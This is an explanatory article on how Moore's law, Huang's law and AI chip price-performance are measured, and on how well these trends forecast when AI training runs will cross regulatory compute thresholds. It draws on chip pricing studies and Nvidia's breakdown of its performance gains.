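# Moore's Law, Huang's Law and the falling cost of AI compute: how the trends are measured and how well they forecast compute thresholds

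## What is measured, and what it means to reach a compute threshold

The price of computation has fallen roughly exponentially for decades, in large part because manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a chip's logic, onto each chip. Training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and since 2023 some governments have attached legal duties to models whose training exceeds a fixed amount, called a training compute threshold. The threshold was 10^26 operations in a United States executive order, since revoked, and is 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Because these thresholds stay fixed while computing gets cheaper, regulators and forecasters want to know when developers will pass them, how many will do so and what it will cost. They base their estimates on records of chip prices and on two rules of thumb about hardware, Moore's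 law and Huang's law.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), governments chose training compute as a trigger because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. The paper calls training compute a crude proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer examination.

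### Operations, speed and number formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

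Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A single A100 would need some 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. These chips are either graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and which Nvidia and others have adapted from graphics to AI, or similar AI accelerators such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

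No real training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most widely cited records of AI training, assumes utilisation of 20 to 60 percent, based on past runs. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, 58,000 at 20 percent and fewer than 20,000 at 60 percent.

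The "16-bit" in that figure is the number format, or precision, which is how many bits represent each number. AI developers have moved from 32 bits (FP32) to 16 (FP16), then to 8 (FP8) and even 4 (FP4), because shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100, for example, reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. A plain count of operations gives an 8-bit multiplication the same weight as a 32-bit one, so a developer who halves the bits reaches 10^26 operations in half the time on the same hardware at the same utilisation.

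The measured rate of chip improvement therefore depends on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* keeps the format fixed by using 32-bit speeds throughout, but modern training mostly avoids that format. Another method multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. The H100 then scores practically the same at 16 bits as at 8, so the trend excludes the gain from shorter numbers. A third method uses each chip's fastest usable format and produces the steepest curve.

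### Price-performance and doubling times

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. It is measured in FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price for people who buy chips, and in FLOP per dollar of rent for people who rent them. The two measures can move differently. The purchase measure usually leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, as the Our World in Data series does, whereas a rental price has to cover those and the owner's profit, and it reacts quickly to shortages.

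Sources report the trend in price-performance sometimes as growth per year and sometimes as a doubling time. At a constant annual growth rate g, the doubling time T in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. With g = 0.49, T is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. In the other direction, g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so that a doubling every two years means growth of 41 percent a year.

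Small differences in g compound into large ones. The 90 percent confidence interval around the 49 percent figure runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies performance per dollar by 4.7 and the upper rate by 12.6. The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

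### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a figure that Gordon Moore settled on in 1975. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that the AI performance of a single GPU more than doubles every two years. The Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims worded it that way in 2020, according to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*. Nvidia has put the rate much higher. Merritt's *Heeding Huang’s Law*, on the company's blog, reports a thousandfold gain in a decade for a single GPU running trained AI models, or about one doubling a year.

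Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip and Huang's law describes chip speed, but neither describes price. If a chip's speed and price both doubled, Huang's law would hold, but buyers would get the same amount of computation per dollar.

Moore regarded his law as a matter of economics. *Understanding Moore's Law*, from Intel, the company he co-founded, words the prediction as a doubling "with a minimal increase in cost". This wording implies that transistors get cheaper. Whether computation also gets cheaper depends on how much arithmetic designers get out of each transistor and on the seller's margin, which is high for Nvidia's AI chips.

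AI chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the release price of Nvidia's flagship at $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. The H100 still performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, because its speed rose by far more than its price. In a later comparison, in constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Treating the 200-fold gain in speed as the fall in the price of computation would overstate that fall by a factor of more than five.

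### Spending multiplied by price-performance

The amount of compute a developer can put into a training run is the money available multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat hardware price-performance as the function that converts an investment in dollars into a budget in operations. It follows that the growth factors multiply as well:

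growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5 times a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 implies that price-performance improved by about 43 percent a year. This is close to the 49 percent that Epoch AI measured directly from chip sales, but the comparison is rough because the direct figure starts only in 2023 and excludes gains from shorter number formats, and the estimate of compute growth ranges from about four to six times a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in compute.

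Engineers' records of the training runs lead to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI split the annual growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times), more chips (1.69 times) and longer training (1.53 times). Utilisation seems to have improved only slightly. More chips and longer use both cost money, and so did part of the gain from faster chips, because those chips were more expensive.

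The table shows how long a tenfold increase in the largest training run, say from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, would take if one of the two factors stopped growing. It uses the rates of 5, 3.5 and 1.43.

| What keeps growing | Growth in compute per year | Years to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance | 5 times | 1.4 |
| Spending only | 3.5 times | 1.8 |
| Price-performance only | 1.43 times | 6.5 |

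The tenfold increase would come about five months late if chips stopped improving altogether, and five years late if budgets stopped growing. This arithmetic treats chip improvement and budget growth as independent, but they are not entirely so. If chips stopped improving, a developer might spend less on them or hurry to buy more.

### Three meanings of "reached"

"When will 10^26 FLOP be reached?" can mean when the first training run will use that much compute, when a given budget will be enough to pay for such a run, or how many models will be above that threshold by a certain year. An answer to one of these questions is of little use for the others.

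The date a compute threshold is first crossed depends mostly on spending by very few companies. In Epoch AI's records, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its estimated training compute was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold, as can easily happen when one developer builds a much larger cluster than anyone had before. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP, the next power of ten, before June 2027.

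The date when a model first crossed a threshold can remain uncertain afterwards, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Where other details are missing, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When its researchers tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With compute growing fivefold a year, an error of that size shifts the crossing date by about six months. What belongs in the total is also open to some argument. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. They put later fine-tuning at about 1 percent of pre-training compute in most cases and up to 14 percent in the largest case they knew of in 2024. A recital of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

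Hardware prices matter most to the second question, which is when a university, a start-up or a small state with a fixed budget could afford such a run. The answer depends on how fast price-performance improves. At 49 percent a year, the cost of a fixed amount of compute falls to a tenth in 5.8 years. The wait is 4.5 or 7.5 years at the ends of the confidence interval, and almost nine at the 30 percent a year that Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 projection. The choice of price trend can therefore double the wait, though it hardly affects the date of the first crossing.

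The meaning of "afford" also depends on whether we count the full price of the chips or only the value they lose during the run. In Epoch AI's projection, an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000 including its share of servers and networking, so the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion to buy. But the run uses them for only 100 days, and the owner can keep using them afterwards. If hardware loses 36 percent of its value each year, a rate Epoch AI also uses, it loses about $80 million to $160 million during the run, before electricity and salaries are counted. Both are defensible answers to what 10^26 FLOP cost with that generation of chips, and they differ by a factor of nearly nine.

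Cheaper hardware is only one reason why AI capabilities spread to smaller developers. Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", in which the investment needed for a given level of performance falls over time, so more actors can reach it. The effect combines hardware price-performance with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs for a fixed result. Their example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware that doubles in price-performance every two years, the rate they cite, would explain a fourfold drop over that period. The remaining factor of fifty presumably came mostly from better algorithms. A FLOP threshold doesn't reflect that part, because better algorithms lower the cost of training a model of a given ability but not the cost of performing 10^26 operations, which depends on hardware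 prices.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Such a forecast requires estimates of the size of the largest training run, the number of models developers will release each year, and how compute will be distributed between the leaders and the rest. In Epoch AI's forecast, the count responded most consistently to the last two. Uncertainty about hardware made little difference, even compared with uncertainty about investment, for which the plausible range in 2030 spanned a factor of about 300.

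Counts also depend on what qualifies as a model. Epoch AI's projection covers only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or were widely used, and treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. When Epoch AI published the projection, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. A regulator responsible for every model above that threshold would have had at least twice as many to deal with as there were notable ones.

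## Sixty years of transistor counts and computing prices

Moore's law began as an observation about manufacturing cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, was about five years old. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a circuit should contain to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, so fewer of the finished circuits work and the cost per component eventually rises. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit.

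Moore wrote that this cheapest size had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall tenfold from 1965 to 1970, or 37 percent a year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based these forecasts on a line through only five points, for the years 1959 to 1964.

Growth continued at about that pace for ten years. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then split the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together give a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design, such as wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate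 components. He thought design could contribute at most another factor of four, because the densest memory chips had little wasted space left. He saw no reason for chip area or line width to depart from their trends, which together had doubled the component count every 1.7 years. His revised forecast was a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

Neither paper contains the often-quoted doubling time of 18 months. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces it to memory chips. From the mid-1970s, a new generation with four times the capacity came out about every three years, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Over a decade, doubling at that rate multiplies the number of transistors by about 100, compared with 32 for doubling every two years.

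### How shrinking made transistors cheaper and faster

Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes the manufacturing cost of a transistor as a product:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of working silicon × silicon area per transistor

Chip makers shrink transistors in steps called nodes. Each node makes the smallest features about 30 percent narrower, which halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). Processing became more expensive with each node, but the industry also moved from time to time to larger wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, and this kept the cost per unit of area almost constant in the long run. The cost of a transistor therefore halved with every node. New nodes came about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that, so the cost fell by 21 percent a year at first and later by 29 percent.

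The industry planned the faster, two-year pace. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a shared timetable for new manufacturing technology so that the suppliers of optics, materials and equipment would be ready at the same time. The timetable grew into an international roadmap, and Flamm credits this coordination with speeding up innovation for more than a decade. The two-year pace ended in 2014, when Intel introduced its 14-nanometre node. The next node took Intel about five years.

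Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The rule behind this, Dennard scaling, takes its name from Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who invented DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. The power that a transistor draws as it switches is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. If every dimension shrinks by 30 percent and engineers lower the voltage in proportion, C and V both drop to 0.7 of their old values and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, each drawing half the power, so the chip runs 40 percent faster without getting hotter.

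This works only as long as the voltage keeps falling. By the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower it further, because transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Intel's clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 and stayed at about 4 gigahertz or below for more than a decade.

Chip makers still had more transistors to use at every node, and they used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. If a fraction p of the work is divisible, n cores speed up the program by a factor of

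1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

a formula known as Amdahl's law. With 90 percent of the work divisible, eight cores run the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

Flamm measured the effect on Intel's desktop processors with SPEC, a widely used set of test programs. Their floating-point performance rose 64 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 34 percent from 2000 to 2004 and 25 percent from 2005 to 2016. On whole-number tasks, growth fell from 58 to 17 percent a year. Intel kept to its two-year schedule for most of that time, so transistor counts became a poor guide to a chip's speed. This matters less for AI training because its arithmetic can be divided efficiently among thousands of cores.

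### The price of a computation since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, tracked the price of computation from clerks adding columns of figures to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is one person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He rated mechanical calculators by how fast they add, early computers by a formula that also includes memory, and modern computers by benchmark programs, then linked the ratings into a single scale. He estimated cost by converting each machine's price into an hourly charge, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding estimated operating costs.

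Adjusted for inflation, the price of a computation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. The price fell by about 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 47 percent a year after that. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent.) For much of the earlier period, computers ran on vacuum tubes and then on separate transistors, so computing prices were falling exponentially before Moore's law could have affected them.

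Estimates for machines built before 1945 differ by up to a factor of three, which hardly matters in a series that spans a factor of seven trillion. The accounting assumptions don't affect the trend much either. AI chips, for example, probably lose value much faster than 10 percent a year, but applying a higher rate to every machine would raise all the capital costs in the same proportion.

The Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matching SPEC scores for general-purpose processors with the processors' prices. They report the decline in base-10 logarithms, so the percentages in their tables look much smaller than ordinary annual rates. The table below converts both studies to ordinary rates.

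| Series | Period | Fall in price per year | Years for computation per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computers | 1945–1980 | 31% | 1.9 |
| Whole computers | 1980–2006 | 47% | 1.1 |
| Processors only | 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Processors only | 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 |
| Processors only | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 |

The last row is less certain than it looks because it averages four benchmarks with different trends. On one of them, the speed of a single floating-point task, the cost of computation rose by 15 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of processors that do well on this benchmark, and shortages after 2020 may also have contributed. On the other three, the cost fell by an average of about 9 percent a year, which is still less than half the rate of the preceding decade. The SPEC results also come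 mainly from high-end servers, so they may not apply to the computers most people buy.

### Did processor prices really stop falling so fast?

The official American index for microprocessors, part of the Producer Price Index, shows a much sharper slowdown. It fell by about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s, 11 percent a year from 2007 to 2011 and 3 percent a year from 2011 until early 2015, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing it. Economists have disagreed about whether the index is accurate.

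Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that the index went wrong because Intel changed how it priced old chips. The Bureau's method tracks the price of the same model from one period to the next. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later releases one twice as fast for the same price. If Intel cuts the price of the old chip to $150, the index falls by half. If Intel leaves the old price alone, the index doesn't move, although a buyer now gets twice the performance for the same money. Within a year of introduction, Intel cut the list price of every model from 2000 and 2001, but of only about 20 percent of models introduced after 2009. Intel may have wanted more revenue from old chips or given discounts that its price list did not show, and the public data are not enough to tell which.

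Byrne and his co-authors instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a chip of a given quality changes. They regressed the logarithm of price on the logarithm of SPEC performance and on the year. Their preferred version uses only prices from early in a chip's life, when list prices are most likely to match what buyers paid. They also tried using all prices, and tried replacing the SPEC score with technical characteristics such as clock speed and memory. The table shows the average annual fall in price.

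| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, early prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Performance, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Characteristics, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Producer Price Index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

All five indexes agree until 2004. After that, their results depend mostly on how they measure quality. Byrne and colleagues object that the characteristics-based index implies no improvement in chip quality from 2010 to 2013, while benchmark scores were still rising.

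Flamm disagrees. He argues that a regression that controls only for speed leaves out important variables, because a chip's price also depends on what it costs to make. In his simulated example, the true price cut is $10, but a regression on speed and time alone estimates a cut of $75. Flamm's own index, built from Intel's price lists, also shows a marked slowdown. It includes about a dozen characteristics, one of which is the chip's architecture. Architecture determines how much work a chip does per clock tick, so the index can capture improvements that clock speed misses.

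He also points to price trends for chips that Intel did not make, which Intel's pricing strategy can't explain. South Korea's export price for DRAM fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose about 2 percent a year until 2016. The quality-adjusted price of finished wafers from contract manufacturers was falling 16 percent a year in 2005 but only 8 percent a year in 2010.

Byrne and colleagues make a good case that the official index exaggerated the slowdown. However, their 42 percent figure depends heavily on the regression for 2010–2011, which gives a fall of 64 percent. Without it, the average fall for 2009–2013 is 32 percent.

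The 42 percent figure also overstates how fast computation got cheaper. In the regressions for those years, a chip with twice the performance sold for about six times the price, so the index adjusts the prices of faster chips by far more than their gain in performance. That may be right for measuring what buyers value, but not for measuring operations per dollar. The paper's simpler figures give a better estimate. List prices of new chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, while performance rose 41 percent a year until 2004 and 29 percent a year afterwards. Dividing price by performance gives a fall of about 37 percent a year before 2004 and 31 percent after. Coyle and Hampton estimate a fall of only 19 percent a year for 2005–2015, perhaps because their sample is server-heavy. On either estimate, the decline slowed but remained substantial until at least the mid-2010s.

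This matters for AI governance because policy papers cite these numbers. Pilz and colleagues describe a 42 percent annual fall in processor prices and a 29 percent annual gain in performance as two trends that raised computation per dollar, but the price figure already includes the performance gain. A reader who multiplied the two would conclude that computation per dollar more than doubled every year, while the list prices and benchmark scores imply growth of about 45 percent a year.

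### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

A dispute about manufacturing costs underlies the one about prices. Intel told its shareholders in 2015 that its transistors were still getting cheaper to make. By Intel's figures, processing a square millimetre of silicon cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002, but a transistor took up 4 percent of its 2002 area. The cost per transistor therefore fell to 11 percent of its 2002 level, or by about 17 percent a year, and it fell fastest at the newest node.

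Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay other companies to make them, all complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to. The problem began around 2012 with the 20- and 22-nanometre nodes. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips and didn't move to a new node between 2011 and 2016. A marketing director at Samsung, which makes chips for other companies, said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising.

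Both accounts could be true, because they probably count different costs. Intel's figures cover processing, but a chip designer also has to pay for the design and for the masks, the stencils used to project the circuit onto the silicon. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. A $270 million design adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100 million of them, but $270 if it makes one million. The same node can therefore lower the cost per transistor for a company that sells in huge volumes and raise it for a smaller one.

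Intel's figures also warrant some caution. Flamm finds it puzzling that area per transistor shrank by exactly 38 percent at five nodes in a row, and suspects that Intel reported a long-run trend rather than measured averages. The industry also lacked the larger wafers that had offset rising costs in the past. In 2005 it expected to move from 300- to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but it had not done so by 2020.

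None of this evidence covers the nodes that AI chips use in 2026, but Flamm's cost formula still applies to any new node. If the share of working chips stays the same, each transistor becomes cheaper only if density rises by a larger percentage than the price of a processed wafer. For example, if 60 percent more transistors fit on a wafer, the wafer price must rise by less than 60 percent. As transistors approach their physical limits, each new node tends to bring a smaller gain in density, so a smaller rise in wafer price is enough to cancel the saving.

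### The growing effort behind the trend

The research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling can rise steeply even when the rate of doubling is steady. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Since the rate of doubling was roughly the same, each researcher's contribution to it had fallen by about 7 percent a year.

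Factories have also become more expensive. Around 2015, the radio station WFDD reported that Intel had spent $11 billion in a year on research and development and another $10 billion on updating its chip plants. Flamm notes that transistor cost figures like Intel's probably leave out research. Chip makers still have to recover research spending from their customers, so the full cost of a transistor has probably fallen more slowly than the processing cost. The trend also depends on sales large enough to pay for the next node, and a forecast that extends it assumes that those sales will keep growing.

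### From processors to AI chips

Most of these series describe general-purpose processors, which do little of the computation in AI training. Coyle and Hampton also applied their method to GPUs, using 32-bit speeds and price data from Epoch AI, and found that the cost of computation fell by 28 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. Progress in GPUs slowed too, but they still became about 3.7 times as cost-effective in the second period, while general-purpose processors improved by only about a quarter. A forecast of AI training costs based on the trend for general-purpose processors would have been far too pessimistic.

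Adopting the older trend of fast, steady gains would also be a mistake, because in the decades of Dennard scaling buyers got faster chips without paying more or using more power. Faster GPUs have generally cost more, and Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that these GPUs have also used more energy. They estimate that Nvidia's B300, a leading AI chip of 2025, costs almost five times as much as that year's top server processors and draws two to three times as much power.

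## Where the speed gains of AI chips came from

Huang's law comes from a remark about scientific simulation. At an Nvidia conference in 2018, Jensen Huang said that the company's GPUs simulated the motion of molecules 25 times as fast as they had five years earlier. That is a doubling every 1.08 years. The Chip Letter quotes him calling this "a supercharged law". Huang contrasted it with tenfold growth under Moore's law, which matches the popular version with a doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years, as Moore predicted, gives a factor of only 5.7 in five years.

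The journalist Tekla Perry named Huang's Law in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. She writes in the article's summary that Huang wanted to count advances in architecture, memory, algorithms and the links between chips, as well as in circuits. His figure measured the time a whole system takes to finish a task, which better software also shortens.

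Later versions of Huang's Law are about AI and the peak speed of a single chip. Mims's 2020 column cited Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who said that the company's chips had become 317 times as fast at an important type of AI calculation between November 2012 and May 2020. That is a doubling every 11 months. Mims's wording of the law requires at least a doubling every two years, which would have been only a 13-fold gain over the same period. In *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, Merritt defines the law as a doubling every year, the rate that Nvidia's thousandfold claim also implies.

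### The thousandfold gain, factor by factor

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk to chip engineers, Dally (2023) showed where the thousandfold gain came from. His chart plots the speeds of seven Nvidia chips, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit number formats as newer chips support them. The speeds are for inference (running a trained model) rather than training.

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous chip | Main changes |
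|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | – | 32-bit numbers, 28 nm process |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7× | Same format and process |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16-bit numbers, 16 nm process |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9× | Matrix instructions |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit whole numbers |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8× | Sparsity, 7 nm process |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2× | 8-bit floating point, 5 nm process |

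Dally attributes a factor of about 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to the manufacturing process and 2 to sparsity. Multiplied together, they give 1,000.

**Number formats.** A circuit multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits. According to Dally's slides, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication in a 45-nanometre process uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit one uses 1.1 and its circuit takes up about a fifth of the area. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the work to a sixteenth, which matches Dally's factor. Researchers found that many neural network calculations were just as accurate with shorter numbers, according to IEEE Spectrum's report on the talk (reprinted by StatNano, 2023).

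**Complex instructions.** Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. This uses about 30 picojoules per instruction, however much arithmetic follows. A basic instruction does one 16-bit multiplication and one addition, which together use 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. The V100 introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third. Its 128 operations use 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30. Including overhead, the energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold reduction, close to Dally's 12.5. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions tensor cores.

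**Manufacturing process.** Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one, but these names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. Dally measured the process's contribution by performance per watt, which improved 2.5 times. This probably understates what Moore's law contributed, because denser chips also gave designers the transistors to build tensor cores. Joel Hruska of the technology site ExtremeTech made a related objection in 2020, quoted in The Chip Letter, that Huang's law cannot exist independently of Moore's law.

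**Sparsity.** Many of the weights in a trained network (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) are close to zero. Developers can set them to exactly zero and retrain the network briefly so the remaining weights compensate. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two weights in every group of four if both are zero, which doubles the effective speed. The fixed pattern matters because zeros in random places would disrupt the flow of data through the chip. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, Dally (2022) called it "surprisingly difficult" to save energy with sparsity, since irregular calculations can easily use more energy than the skipped arithmetic saves.

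The next table shows how much of the growth remains without some of these factors.

| Factors included | Gain in ten years | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,000× | 1.0 |
| All except number formats | 62.5× | 1.7 |
| Instructions and process only | 31× | 2.0 |
| Process only | 2.5× | 7.6 |

Without shorter number formats and sparsity, Nvidia's chips improved at about the pace of Moore's law. This result credits shorter formats with a factor of 16, following the square rule, under which halving the bits quadruples a chip's speed. On actual chips, halving the bits usually only doubles the speed. One likely reason is that the work of moving and storing numbers shrinks only in proportion to their length. If each halving counts as a doubling, the step from 32 to 8 bits accounts for a factor of 4. Instructions, process and other design improvements then account for a factor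 of 125, or a doubling every 1.4 years. The underlying rate was therefore between a doubling every 1.4 years and one every two years, depending on how much of the gain is credited to shorter formats.

All these figures are for peak speed, but real training runs also benefit from better software. Dally reported that, on a set of standard training tests, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first results two and a half years earlier. Software improvements alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over the same period. A forecaster who uses completed training runs to measure hardware progress would count some of these software gains as improvements in the chips.

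### Five thousandfold, with two dies

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the chart to the B200, the first Blackwell-generation chip, which raised the gain to 5,000-fold over the 12 years since 2012. The B200 supports 4-bit numbers, which raised the factor for number formats from 16 to 32. The process factor rose from 2.5 to 3. Dally also added a factor of 2 for the size of the die, the single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The product of all the factors is 4,800, which he rounds up to 5,000.

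The B200 consists of two dies, each as large as chip-making equipment can print, that software treats as one GPU. In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that Nvidia had "cheated a little bit" by using two dies and that the gain was really 2,500-fold. The second die makes the product faster, but the buyer also pays for twice as much silicon. Without the second die, the shorter number formats and sparsity, the gain is 37.5-fold in 12 years, or a doubling every 2.3 years.

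Energy efficiency improved less than speed did, by 1,250-fold according to Dally's 2024 slides, so the power a GPU draws must have risen about fourfold. The slides list 300 watts for the 2012 chip and 700 watts for the H100, and Del Sozzo and colleagues give 1,100 watts for the B300 of 2025. Data centres have to supply that power and remove the heat, which adds to the cost of a training run even if the chip's price stays the same.

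### Which gains can happen again?

Most of the possible gain from complex instructions has already been made. According to Dally's 2026 talk, the energy overhead is now about 11 percent. Eliminating it would save roughly a tenth of the energy, a small gain next to the 12.5-fold improvement since 2012.

There is also limited room to make numbers shorter. Four bits can represent only 16 values, two bits only four, and one bit only two. Nvidia makes its 4-bit format, NVFP4, accurate enough by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia also limits the range of values. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, capping them can be better because the 16 available values can then be used for the many weights near zero. Dally said that this makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

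He expects future chips to use "quite a bit less than four bits" and mentioned coding methods that average less than one bit per symbol. Such codes save memory and data transfer, but it is less clear whether they would speed up the arithmetic. Going from four bits to one would mean halving the number of bits twice more. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would become four times as fast, which is the gain Huang's law requires every two years.

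Sparsity could provide larger gains if networks worked well with three quarters or nine tenths of their weights removed, or if chips could also skip zeros in the intermediate results. But it matters little for training thresholds. Developers typically remove weights after training, and Nvidia's specifications for its newest GPU, Rubin, include sparsity only in the inference speed and list all training speeds as "dense", meaning without sparsity.

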